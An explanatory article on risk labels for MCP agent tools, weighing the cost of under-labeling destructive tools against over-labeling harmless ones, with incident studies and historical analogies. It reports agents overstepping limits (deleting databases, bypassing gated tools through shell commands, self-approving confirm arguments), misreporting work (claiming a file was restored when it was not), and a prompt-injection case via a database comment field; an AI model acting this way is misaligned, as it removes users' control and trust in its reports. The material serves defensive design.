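# Under-labeling and over-labeling the risk of AI agent tools: the two costs and where to set the threshold

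## Tools, risk labels and the approval gate

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions to carry out a task. The model itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model. For example, a tool might query a database, delete a file or send an email. Some of these actions cannot be undone, so many systems hold certain tool calls until a person approves them and run the rest immediately. A risk label, which is a short classification of the consequences a tool can have, usually determines which calls are held.

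A label can understate or overstate a tool's risk. If a tool that deletes data is labeled "read-only", the deletion runs before anyone sees it. Labeling a harmless lookup "destructive" means a person has to stop and approve it, perhaps dozens of times a day, and that person may eventually approve without reading or switch the approvals off. A designer can often make one error rarer only by making the other more common, so it matters how much harm each one does.

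### From the model's request to the tool's effect

For example, an online shop might connect an agent to its order database through a server that offers four tools. `list_tables` returns the names of the tables, `read_rows` returns rows from one table, `run_query` executes any command it receives in SQL (the standard database language), and `drop_table` deletes a table and its contents.

The agent reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer tools to applications. The application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or chat program, is the host. It runs the model and keeps one connector, or client, for each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions. It also keeps the full conversation away from servers,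 so the database server receives a command without the conversation that led to it.

The client sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server returns each tool's name, a description, a schema of the arguments it accepts and sometimes annotations about its behavior. The host passes the tools to the model. When the user asks which customers ordered twice last week, the model writes a structured request that names `run_query` and includes a line of SQL. The query has not run yet. The request is still text inside the host, which can forward it, refuse it or show it to the user. The server executes the query only when the client sends a `tools/call` message. It then returns the result for the model to use.

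The gate sits in that pause before `tools/call`. It is any step that holds a tool call until someone or something approves it. Often it is a dialog that shows the tool's name and arguments, with buttons to allow or refuse the call. Here, "prompt" means such a request for a person's approval, though elsewhere it means the text a user gives to a model.

An MCP server can also hold a call for approval. It does this through elicitation, in which the server sends the user a question through the host, so it works only if the host can relay the question. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) describes a database server whose drop-database tool requests confirmation this way but goes ahead without it when the host does not support elicitation. By default, several hosts, including Cline and LibreChat, neither relay such questions nor prompt the user before a call. With that server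 connected to one of these hosts, a single mistaken call deletes the database without anyone being asked. Adding a `confirm` argument that must be true does not help much, because models in the paper's live runs filled it in themselves, approving their own calls.

The Model Context Protocol overview requires hosts to obtain explicit consent "before invoking any tool", though the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, recommends only that a person always be able to deny a call and that clients seek confirmation for "sensitive operations". Following this milder recommendation requires some way to tell sensitive calls from the rest, and a label is the simplest.

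### The four MCP hints

MCP's own labels are four true-or-false annotations that a tool's author can add. They date from March 2025, and MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to them in the current revision, from July 2026. The meanings and defaults below come from the MCP schema, and the example uses come from a March 2026 post by the MCP maintainers.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a host can do when it is true |
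|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

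`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only when `readOnlyHint` is false. Idempotence doesn't indicate how dangerous a tool is. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies cancelling an order as both destructive and idempotent, since a second cancellation changes nothing. Creating a calendar event is not destructive, but it isn't idempotent either, because doing it twice leaves the user with a duplicate to delete.

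Under the defaults, a tool with no annotations is treated as one that may change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside its own system. That is right in the important respects for an unannotated `drop_table` but entirely wrong for an unannotated `list_tables`. Hints were missing from about a quarter of tools in the census of *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) and from well over half in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026). Even when present, a destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined.

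A hint can also be wrong, because nothing in the protocol compares it with the tool's code. An author can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every field a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the maintainers' post, most clients treat a server as trusted if the user installed it and make no further distinction.

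When a cautious host knows nothing about a server, it can act on the server's "destructive" labels and ignore its "read-only" labels. This works somewhat better than trusting every label or none, because a false "read-only" label removes an approval prompt that should have appeared, while a false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary one.

### Declared and inferred labels

An MCP hint is a declared label, in which the tool's author states how the tool behaves. A system can instead infer a label from the tool's name, documentation, schema or code. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations* describes a crude version of this, in which an agent framework derives hints from patterns in tool names. The framework labels `config.set` as idempotent and `session.create` as closed-world. Names are weak evidence because a risky tool can have a harmless-sounding name, such as `run_query`.

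*POLAR* (2026), a system that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse, uses a language model to draft annotations from a tool's documentation. It instructs the model to treat the documentation as untrusted data, because a hostile author could write the desired annotation into it. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, computes a tool's tier almost entirely from the resources the tool touches, such as files, code repositories or the clock. It enforces the same asymmetry between warnings and reassurances by letting an author declare a tool harder to undo than the computed tier implies, but never easier. A build does not start if it contains a tool declared easier to undo than its computed tier implies.

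The approval gate uses a tool's risk label regardless of where the label came from. Databricks' *Interface*, a reference page for developers, describes a simple version in which each tool can have an effect field, and the gate requires approval if the field is set to write, update or destructive. Inferred labels are more complicated because they may be uncertain. If a classifier gives a tool named `archive_orders` a 30 percent chance of being destructive, someone has to choose the probability above which the gate requires approval.

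### Read-only, reversible and harmless

People use these words almost interchangeably when they discuss whether a tool is safe, and the confusion leads to wrong labels.

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete data in any system. `read_rows` fits this definition but can still do harm. Suppose the orders table has a comment field that customers fill in, and one customer writes there an instruction to email the whole customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the row, and the model takes the comment for an instruction. If the session also includes an email tool, the agent emails the list to that address. This can happen because language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in what they read. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal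 trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. A label on `read_rows` alone cannot capture the risk. The MCP maintainers conclude that the risk is a property of the session, and that a tool such as `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state exists, the person or account the agent acts for can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A `drop_table` call can fail all three, even in a shop with nightly backups. The backup lacks today's orders. If only the database administrator can restore it, the agent's user cannot undo the call alone. If the website showed customers an empty order history for ten minutes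 and some of them ordered again, restoring the table does not undo those orders.

Disclosure fails the test because restoring a backup can't make a reader forget. An author who took MCP's definition literally could mark an email-sending tool as additive, since it only adds a message to a mailbox. Kovalenko and Redchych class it as destructive because they judge a tool by its consequences, and the recipients have read the message. Yao and colleagues use a similar standard. They count a tool as destructive if any possible call could permanently erase or overwrite data, and they also include tools that send messages, transfer funds or execute any command they receive. An approval gate needs this broader definition of "destructive", although it still doesn't cover the harm that `read_rows` can do.

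### Under-labeling and over-labeling

Set a tool's true effect against its label, and two of the four combinations are errors.

| | Label "read-only": the call runs at once | Label "destructive": the call waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool only reads** | Correct: `list_tables` runs without a prompt | Over-labeling: every `list_tables` call causes a prompt |
| **Tool can destroy** | Under-labeling: `drop_table` runs without a prompt | Correct: `drop_table` waits for a person |

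Under-labeling gives a tool a safer label than its effects warrant, so its calls skip the gate. Over-labeling gives a tool too dangerous a label, so the gate stops its calls needlessly. An under-labeled `drop_table` does no damage until the model issues an unwanted call, meaning one the user would have refused if they had understood it. Many destructive calls are wanted, since people sometimes need to delete a table. An over-labeled `list_tables` delays the work by a few seconds per call, and the delays add up with use. Even when a dangerous tool is correctly labeled (the lower-right cell), a reviewer can still approve the wrong deletion.

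Real labels appear to contain both errors. Waghmare and Sufi translated the MCP hints of 481 tools into their own classes and compared the result with a registry of ratings they had drafted with AI assistance. At their approval threshold, 20 tools needed approval under the registry but not under the hints, and 41 needed it under the hints but not under the registry. The registry is a draft, so some of these 61 disagreements may be errors in its ratings.

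### Why `run_query` is the hard case

`run_query` does not fit into the table because it can either read data, as with `SELECT name FROM customers`, or do exactly what `drop_table` does, as with `DROP TABLE customers`. Commercial tools work the same way. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes `execute_sql`, a single tool for the BigQuery database service that accepts SELECT, INSERT, DELETE and DROP TABLE. Google labels it destructive and not read-only, and points users to a separate read-only version when that is enough. Even a DROP TABLE call may delete nothing, because an optional `dryRun` argument makes BigQuery check the query and return statistics about it without running it.

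A tool's label has to cover the worst call the tool accepts. If e(t, a) is the severity of calling tool t with arguments a, the label is the maximum of e(t, a) over all possible a, which makes `run_query` destructive. But suppose 97 of every 100 calls to `run_query` are plain lookups. Any single label is then wrong for some calls. Labeling the tool "destructive" gives the user 97 prompts for calls that change nothing, while labeling it "read-only" lets the other three calls run without a prompt.

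The alternative is to judge each call, including its arguments. The risk tiers in *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) work this way, so a delete limited by a filter and a delete of everything can land in different tiers even though they use the same tool. A SQL query isn't necessarily safe to let through just because it begins with SELECT. `SELECT purge_old_orders()` deletes rows if `purge_old_orders` is a stored function that does so, and you can't tell whether it is from the query text. Waghmare and Sufi therefore start from the tool's broadest effect and lower the class only when the arguments match a narrow, explicitly defined form. Missing or unrecognized arguments keep the severe class. This protects against surprises, but it also gates every harmless query that nobody has written a rule for.

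Model Context Protocol (MCP) hints cannot express the risk of a particular call, because they are part of the tool's definition, which the host receives before any call is made. An MCP interest group is considering whether the protocol should include runtime annotations. For now, a host has to inspect the SQL itself to run lookups and hold deletions for approval.

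## Under-labeling: a destructive tool marked read-only

Suppose the author of the shop's database server adds a fifth tool, `prune_orders`, which deletes every order older than a given date. The author copies `read_rows` and forgets to change the annotations, so `readOnlyHint` stays true and the host skips the approval prompt. For weeks this does no harm, because the model passes sensible dates and the tool deletes only orders the user wanted gone. Then a user asks the agent to clear out last year's test orders, and the model passes today's date. The host runs the call without a prompt, and the tool deletes the shop's order history before anyone sees the call.

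The wrong label didn't cause the model's mistake. It removed the pause in which a person might have caught it. The expected loss from one ungated call is

expected loss = u × H,

where u is the chance that the call is unwanted and H is the average loss when an unwanted call runs. If one call in 2,000 is unwanted and the average loss is $200,000, each call carries an expected loss of $100, even though 1,999 of the 2,000 do what the user asked. If a reviewer would have stopped a share q of the unwanted calls, the wrong label accounts for q × u × H of this.

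H is easy to underestimate from experience. If 99 of every 100 unwanted calls delete $100 of scratch data and the other one destroys $500,000 of customer records, the average loss is about $5,100 per call. A team that has had only the small accidents would estimate $100.

### What unwanted calls have cost

Most of the evidence on H comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures that happened during ordinary work, without an attacker. They graded each failure from 1 (trivial) to 5 (immediate, irreversible harm). They rated 176 failures level 4, meaning severe damage that people could repair with a lot of manual work, and another 150 level 5. Users lost data in 170 of the failures.

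In 2025, a coding agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and wrote 555 lines of replacements that did not work. The user reported that this compromised 23 days of development. The paper also cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database the same year during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Neither account mentions a wrong risk label, so these cases indicate how large H can be but not how often bad labels lead to such losses.

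The damage was worse in tasks that require changing things. Of the reported failures, 65.1 percent in bug fixing and 68.4 percent in setup and configuration reached level 4 or 5. The share was below half for optimization and documentation, which Al Hasan and Biswas treat as read-only work. This comparison is rough because an agent that optimizes code usually edits it. The categories also describe what the user asked for, and the data doesn't record how the tools were labeled. People are more likely to report a deleted project than a slightly wrong comment, which pushes all of these percentages up. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate u, which would also require a count of the calls that went well.

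### Making the loss smaller

A team can reduce H without changing the label. The table below uses invented figures for the `prune_orders` mistake and keeps u at one in 2,000.

| Protection | What the shop loses | H | u × H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole order history | $200,000 | $100 |
| Nightly backup | Today's orders and some hours of restoring | $6,000 | $3 |
| Continuous log of changes | The time it takes to replay the log to just before the call | $500 | $0.25 |
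| Database account without permission to delete | Nothing, because the database returns an error | $0 | $0 |

Git protects code as the log protects the database. It can restore any file the developer has committed, but not edits that nobody committed. Both protections depend on the agent being unable to reach them. If the account that deletes the orders can also delete the backups, H returns to its value in the first row.

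The last row is the strongest because it doesn't rely on anyone having described the tool correctly. Two security advisories from 2026 report flaws in tools that were supposed to be read-only. ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, offers agents a SQL tool for read-only queries. Vulners' *CVE-2026-48774* reports that several versions of the tool violated this documented contract because its check on the query text let through some statements that change data. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) reports a similar gap in the read-only mode of Amazon's MCP server for MySQL databases.

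In both cases, the developers intended the tools to be read-only and wrote code to enforce this, but the code had a flaw. Neither advisory attributed the problem to a careless MCP hint. A host that skipped the prompt for such a tool would still have been exposed. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, carries a recommendation to give the ProxySQL tool a database user that can only read. AWS similarly says the effective boundary is the database user's permissions, and calls its own read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard".

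Narrow credentials that stop an agent from deleting anything also block the deletions people want. Backups and logs can't reverse effects outside the system, such as a sent email or a completed trade. For tools like these, H stays high, and preventing harm depends more on the gate.

### Why the error stays hidden

Users soon learn that a tool is over-labeled because they see a prompt each time it runs. When a tool is under-labeled, they see no sign of the error. Its calls succeed and return results, and the growing list of log entries looks like proof that the tool is safe.

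A record without complaints is weak proof that a tool is read-only. If a tool makes an unwanted deletion in one of every 2,000 calls on average, it has a 61 percent chance of making none in its first 1,000. Even a much longer clean record wouldn't show that the tool only reads, because people don't complain about deletions they wanted. To find out, someone has to inspect the code or compare the data before and after a call, and people rarely do that for a tool they believe is harmless.

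This also biases how labels change over time. Users complain about unnecessary prompts, so maintainers relax the labels that are too cautious, but users report missing prompts only after a tool has done damage. Unless someone audits the labels, a collection that starts with equal numbers of over-labeled and under-labeled tools will tend to end up with more under-labeled ones.

Finding the cause of the damage may take a while. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked an agent to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who noticed only six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived. Nothing was deleted in this case, but a missing table that people consult only at year-end could go unnoticed for just as long.

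The agent's own account of its work may also fail to alert the user. In 86 of the 547 incidents, the agent reported that it had done or investigated something without evidence that it had. One agent changed a configuration file against the user's explicit instructions, then reported that it had restored the file when the changes were still there. A user who relies on the agent's end-of-session summary could miss an unwanted deletion that a confirmation prompt would have shown them.

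### When the host reuses the label

A host can use the label for other decisions besides whether to show a prompt, and a wrong label affects each of them too.

A host can save time by running read-only calls in parallel, since their order doesn't matter. Suppose the model calls a tool to get last month's revenue and, in the same turn, calls the mislabeled `prune_orders`. The revenue query might run before, during or after the deletion, which changes the total, and the model has no way to determine which total it received. Running calls in parallel can also directly increase the loss. A model that has misinterpreted the task may request eight deletions at once, and all eight will have finished before the user sees the result of the first, whereas the user might have stopped a sequence after one deletion.

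Retries create a similar problem. Repeating a lookup after a lost connection is harmless, so a host may automatically retry any tool marked read-only. If the tool actually charges a customer, and the connection fails after the charge goes through, the retry charges the customer a second time.

The more serious case is a "read-only mode", in which the host offers the model only tools labeled read-only. People switch this on when they want an agent to look around without changing anything, often in systems where a mistake would do serious damage. The mislabeled tool passes the filter, and the user, believing that nothing can change, may connect the agent to the live database instead of a copy and give it looser instructions. That raises H and probably u, whereas outside this mode the wrong label only removes the check.

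A host can avoid this by enforcing the mode outside the labels, for example by connecting through a database account that can only read. The filter then mainly keeps the model from wasting time on calls that will fail.

### Google Web Accelerator

The web had a version of this problem in 2005. Every request a browser sends carries a method, and the two most common are GET, which asks for a page, and POST, which submits something. A later edition of the HTTP standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident*, defines a method as safe if its "defined semantics are essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe by this definition. The current edition, *HTTP Semantics* (RFC Editor, 2022), still includes the category of safe methods.

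The definition describes what the method is supposed to mean, but a programmer can still write a page that deletes a record when it receives a GET request. Many did, because an ordinary link sends a GET and was the easiest way to make a "delete" button. In effect, they had marked a destructive action read-only. For years this did little harm, because a person had to click the link and usually had to confirm the deletion in a pop-up box.

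Then Google released Web Accelerator, a browser add-on that fetched linked pages in advance so that they would open faster. Users of Backpack, an online organizer made by the software company 37signals, reported that their pages were disappearing. In *Google Web Accelerator*, on the 37signals blog, Jason (2005) recalled that the staff were "stumped" until they found that the add-on was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this". It also ignored the confirmation boxes, which were scripts attached to the links. One reader replied that the add-on had deleted important sales leads from his company's database. Another couldn't use his webmail because the add-on kept following the "sign out" link.

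Readers who tested the add-on disagreed about which links it followed, and even more about who was at fault. Under the standard of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Sivonen (2005) argued on a web standards mailing list that the accelerator was working properly and the applications were broken. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, answered this line of argument with the standards' own definition of "SHOULD NOT", which allows exceptions. In the comments on the 37signals post, the company's David Heinemeier Hansson argued that many developers had considered a login page reason enough for an exception, since automated programs could not get past it. The accelerator could, because it ran in the browser of a logged-in user. More than a year later, *Google Web Accelerator Debate* (2006) still described the question of blame as open.

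Both sides had a point, but the timing matters more here than who was to blame. The links had been misclassified all along, but people had compensated for the error. The links became dangerous when a program began to act on the classification. 37signals stopped the deletions by refusing requests marked as prefetching, which protected its users from this add-on but did not change the links.

Most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined did not use MCP's destructive hint, so a tool author who sets hints carelessly may see no consequences today. If an update to a popular host makes it skip prompts for tools marked read-only, every installed tool with a false `readOnlyHint` will start running without a prompt.

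### How many tools make undeclared changes

Two studies from 2026 compared the documentation of MCP servers with their code. They show how often someone who labels a tool from its description would have incomplete information. Neither study examined the hints, so neither gives the rate of incorrect `readOnlyHint` values.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. A language model compared each usable description with the tool's code, looking once for agreement and once for disagreement, with a further round to settle conflicts. It flagged 1,907 tools as mismatches, or 9.93 percent of the total, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one.

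Most of these mismatches have little to do with under-labeling. In the most common kind, the description promised features the code did not have, which wastes the agent's time but doesn't delete anything. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 percent of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. That is under 3 percent of the tools with usable descriptions, and it also includes tools that leak data or use excessive resources.

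The figure could still undercount hidden changes, because Shi and colleagues filed each tool under one main type of mismatch. In one of their examples, the description says the tool executes SQL queries "safely" on a salaries database, but the code runs any SQL it receives and commits the result. That tool both overclaims and makes undeclared changes. Another description says that the user must approve each order before it goes to a financial exchange, but the code submits the order directly. A host developer who read that description might reasonably leave out their own approval prompt, and orders would then go through without the user being asked.

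The checker also missed some mismatches. The researchers found five when they reviewed 200 tools it had passed. At that rate, the roughly 15,000 tools it passed would contain close to 380 mismatches, though five cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, studied a larger sample with a coarser measure. They listed the functions in the code of 10,240 servers and found that in about 13 percent of servers, the documentation mentioned less than 80 percent of the functions. One of these servers presented its GitHub integration as read-only but contained an undocumented function that modifies user information. Severe mismatches were rare among the most popular servers, so a typical user probably encounters fewer of them than the overall figure suggests.

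Users also may not want to be asked about every undocumented change. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a tool described as looking up a user's profile. One also records the time of the lookup, and the other deletes the user. Both write to the database, so `readOnlyHint: true` would be false for both. But H is close to zero for the timestamp, and a prompt before each lookup would protect nothing.

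Existing security scanners don't help much in finding either kind. Shi and colleagues built 40 test tools that each changed stored data or settings without declaring it, and ran four scanners on them. The best scanner flagged 12, and two others flagged one each. Their own checker found 39, but it needs the source code, which a host connecting to somebody else's remote server usually doesn't have.

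## Over-labeling: lost time, avoided tools and gates switched off

After losing its order history, the shop might label every tool on its database server "destructive", including `list_tables`. The host would then ask before each call, so no deletion could run unseen. But the prompts take up people's time, a strongly worded warning can make the agent avoid a tool, and users who tire of the prompts may switch them off.

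### What a needless prompt costs

A prompt takes a few seconds to read and answer. It can also pull someone out of other work, and getting back into that work often takes longer than the click. A simple estimate of the cost per prompt is

c = w × (t + i × r),

where w is the value of the person's time, t is the time to read and answer, i is the share of prompts that interrupt other work, and r is the time it takes to resume that work. Suppose the person's time is worth $90 an hour, an answer takes 8 seconds, and one prompt in ten costs another two minutes. The average prompt then takes 20 seconds and costs 50 cents. All of these inputs are assumptions, and c changes a lot with them. It drops to 5 cents if someone who is already watching the agent answers in 2 seconds, and rises to $3.20 if every prompt interrupts other work.

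A needless prompt costs fifty cents, far less than a deleted database, but the user pays it on every call. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approving each action by hand means making "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. At 40 needless prompts a day, a developer loses $20, or $5,000 over 250 working days. Most of this loss comes from the tools an agent calls most often, so correcting the label on `list_tables` could save more than correcting the labels on twenty tools that run once a month.

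A prompt can cost more than it saves even when the label is right. With a continuous log of changes, the expected loss from a `prune_orders` call was 25 cents, so a 50-cent prompt would lose money even if the reviewer caught every unwanted call.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. One interviewee complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" cancels out the time the agent is supposed to save. At that rate the person can't do any other work while the agent runs.

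Anthropic's figures provide a rough check on c. Its coding agent, Claude Code, now has an "auto mode" in which an automated check replaces most prompts. Business customers who adopted it ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). If pull requests measured output perfectly and the whole gain came from removing prompts, the gain would be worth $180 a day for the developer above. That is 90 cents per prompt at 200 prompts a day, or $4.50 at 40. These estimates are probably too high, since early adopters may already have been more productive, and auto mode also lets people run several sessions at once.

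### Runs with nobody there to answer

The formula assumes that someone is at the keyboard. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent in auto mode at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If the host had stopped at 10:05 to ask whether the agent could list some tables, he would have found that question in the morning instead of the pull requests. If one prompt in 100 arrives when nobody is there and stalls a run worth $50, that adds 50 cents to c, which doubles it.

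*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) compares how hosts handle an approval request that nobody answers. Joshi built one host and tried ten others by hand. Five of those ten showed how they handle the wait, and four of the five waited with no time limit. A host can also display "nothing running" while a session is waiting for approval.

A time limit followed by a refusal ends the wait, but the host is then answering for the user. Joshi's own rule is that an unattended run should immediately refuse anything that needs approval and tell the model that nobody is there. Under that rule, a nightly sales report that calls an over-labeled `list_tables` would fail within seconds, and its owner would have to write a rule allowing the tool. Running unattended jobs in the most permissive mode needs no setup, but if such a job reads a web page containing an attacker's instructions, the agent can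 act on them with full access to the machine and the network. Over-labeling makes this mode more tempting because every harmless tool with a danger label otherwise needs its own exception.

### When the agent avoids the tool

A danger label can also change what the model does. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, gave agents a harmless tool that reports a computer's name, load and disk usage, then asked them for a routine status check. In half of the 360 runs, the tool's description included a strong warning to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and not to call it if the code was unreadable.

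| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent called the tool | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Agent used a substitute | 6.7% | 45.0% |
| Agent completed the task | 98.9% | 96.7% |

The agents moved their work to the shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. Someone who monitored only whether the agents finished their tasks would hardly have noticed.

The drop varied widely between models. The share of runs that used the tool fell from 80 to 20 percent with DeepSeek's model, but only from 98.3 to 91.7 percent with MiniMax's. It also varied between hosts, with Claude Code losing far fewer calls than the other two. Han ran each combination of model and host only 20 times per condition, so the 41-point average drop does not reliably predict what would happen in another setup.

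The warning was useful when the tool was dangerous. When Han built a malicious tool with the same name and description, the warning cut the share of runs that called it from 90.6 to 9.4 percent. But the agents were not good at telling harmless tools from malicious ones. When one of each was available, with similar descriptions, the warning reduced calls to the malicious tool from 82.2 to 2.2 percent of runs, and calls to the harmless one from 82.8 to 38.3 percent. With the warning, the agent used neither tool in 111 of 180 runs.

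These results don't carry over directly to MCP hints. Han's warning was an instruction to the model, which seems to be what caused the effect. When Han put neutral text of the same length on the malicious tool, agents called it in 96.7 percent of runs. A bare `destructiveHint: true` contains no instruction, and a host may never show it to the model, so it might not change the model's behavior. The risk of avoidance is greatest when someone writes the danger label into the description as a rule. The risk would probably be greater for a tool on a remote server, where the model cannot read the code and the warning amounts to a ban.

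Avoiding a tool can make the agent more dangerous, because the substitute can often do more than the tool it replaces. `list_tables` can only return table names, whatever the model sends it. To get the same list through the shell, the agent might log in to the database with a password it finds in the project's settings, and that account may be able to delete tables. A badly written command could then damage the database.

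Shell commands also bypass many of the rules that hosts apply to narrower tools. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, part of the problem was that the host's rules for its own file tools did not cover shell commands. For example, an agent that could not delete a file with the host's tool could still run `rm`. Hosts try to catch such commands by matching their text, but an agent can delete the same file with `find -delete` or a line of Python.

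The detour can expose data too. In another of Han's experiments, a malicious tool was the only intended way to finish the task. With the warning, data reached the attacker in 1.7 percent of runs, but in 76.1 percent secrets still ended up in the conversation, in a reply or on disk. In most of those runs the agent never called the tool and came across the secrets while reading code and files or using the shell. Because the tool was malicious, the result doesn't show how often a detour around a harmless tool would leak data.

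If the host also gates the shell, an agent that uses it to avoid a gated tool still triggers an approval prompt. The reviewer then has to judge a line of shell code, which is harder than judging a call to `list_tables`.

### When users switch the gate off

Claude Code's shell tool, Bash, has the same problem as `run_query` because its label has to cover everything from listing files to erasing a disk. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the older default was to ask before every Bash command and file write. Anthropic thinks most of the resulting prompts were for safe, routine commands, so the label was too cautious for most calls even though it was right for the tool as a whole.

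Many users turned off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain Bash commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a Bash prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

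Some of these rules usefully correct an over-label and leave the rest of the gate in place, such as one that allows `git status`, which only reports what has changed in a project. But 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files. Anthropic does not specify whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so between about a quarter and a half of active users had in effect allowed any shell command.

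How much protection a user gives up depends on how broadly the host applies the user's answer to a prompt. Suppose the shop's user has just seen a needless prompt for `SELECT name FROM customers`.

| The user's answer | What runs without a prompt from then on |
|---|---|
| Allow once | Nothing more |
| Always allow this exact query | This query only |
| Always allow `run_query` | Every query, including `DROP TABLE customers` |
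| Switch prompts off | Every tool, including `drop_table` |

A user who gives the third answer under-labels one tool, and a user who gives the last under-labels all of them. Claude Code has a flag for this, which disables all permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The host then treats every tool as read-only. `drop_table` was labeled correctly, but it loses its gate because of the prompts that `list_tables` and `run_query` caused.

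Switching the gate off can even be a reasonable choice for the user. Say the shop's agent makes 100 destructive calls a year, each with an expected loss of $100, and a reviewer would stop half of the unwanted ones. The gate then prevents $5,000 of expected losses a year. With accurate labels, it produces 100 prompts at a total cost of $50 and is clearly worth keeping. If over-labeling adds 10,000 needless prompts, the gate costs $5,050, and the user saves $50 by turning it off, even though the tools are as dangerous as before. The gate is worth even less if the extra prompts have also made the reviewer less attentive.

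Zhong and colleagues found accidents that followed from such choices. Their 290 reports cover 13 coding agents between February 2024 and March 2026, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports involved both). One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. During a later job, with the protection still off, the agent deleted 90 percent of the project.

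According to Zhong and colleagues, people accept the risk of automatic approval because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts per session. Their data can't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because they don't include the number of sessions that used it without trouble. The 80 reports are 28 percent of the total, close to the 25 percent of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This match is weak evidence that bypassing adds almost no risk, because the full set covers many products over two years and includes 83 reports of weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone.

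### User Account Control in Windows Vista

Microsoft had a similar problem with Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007. Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which asked for approval before a program could change the system. Programmers had long been able to rely on their software running with full administrator rights, so many programs requested those rights without needing them. In effect, these programs were labeled as riskier than they were.

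In *User Account Control*, Microsoft vice president Fathi reported that 775,312 different programs caused prompts in Vista's first months, and that half of all sessions included at least one prompt. Windows itself caused about 40 percent of the prompts. People who ran a program downloaded with Internet Explorer often had to answer two prompts in a row, one from the browser and one from UAC.

The annoyance did some good, because it led software makers to rewrite their programs to work without administrator rights. By August 2008, the number of programs and tasks causing prompts had fallen to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt to a third. Fathi also expected some decline because people install less software as a computer gets older. Prompts from MCP hosts could similarly push tool authors to correct their hints, but only if users complain to the authors before switching the prompts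 off.

Some of Vista's more expert users switched UAC off, and the magazine *Maximum PC* claimed that most users had. Microsoft responded in *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) with data from 9 million sessions in late 2007. UAC was on in 88 percent of consumer sessions, up from 84 percent, so most people evidently tolerated it.

That leaves about one session in eight without UAC, half the share of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. Vista users saw fewer prompts, since many of their sessions had none. Vista's off switch was also, as Fathi put it, "admittedly hard to find". The comparison fits the idea that more needless prompts lead more people to turn prompts off, but the two groups of users are too different for this to be strong evidence.

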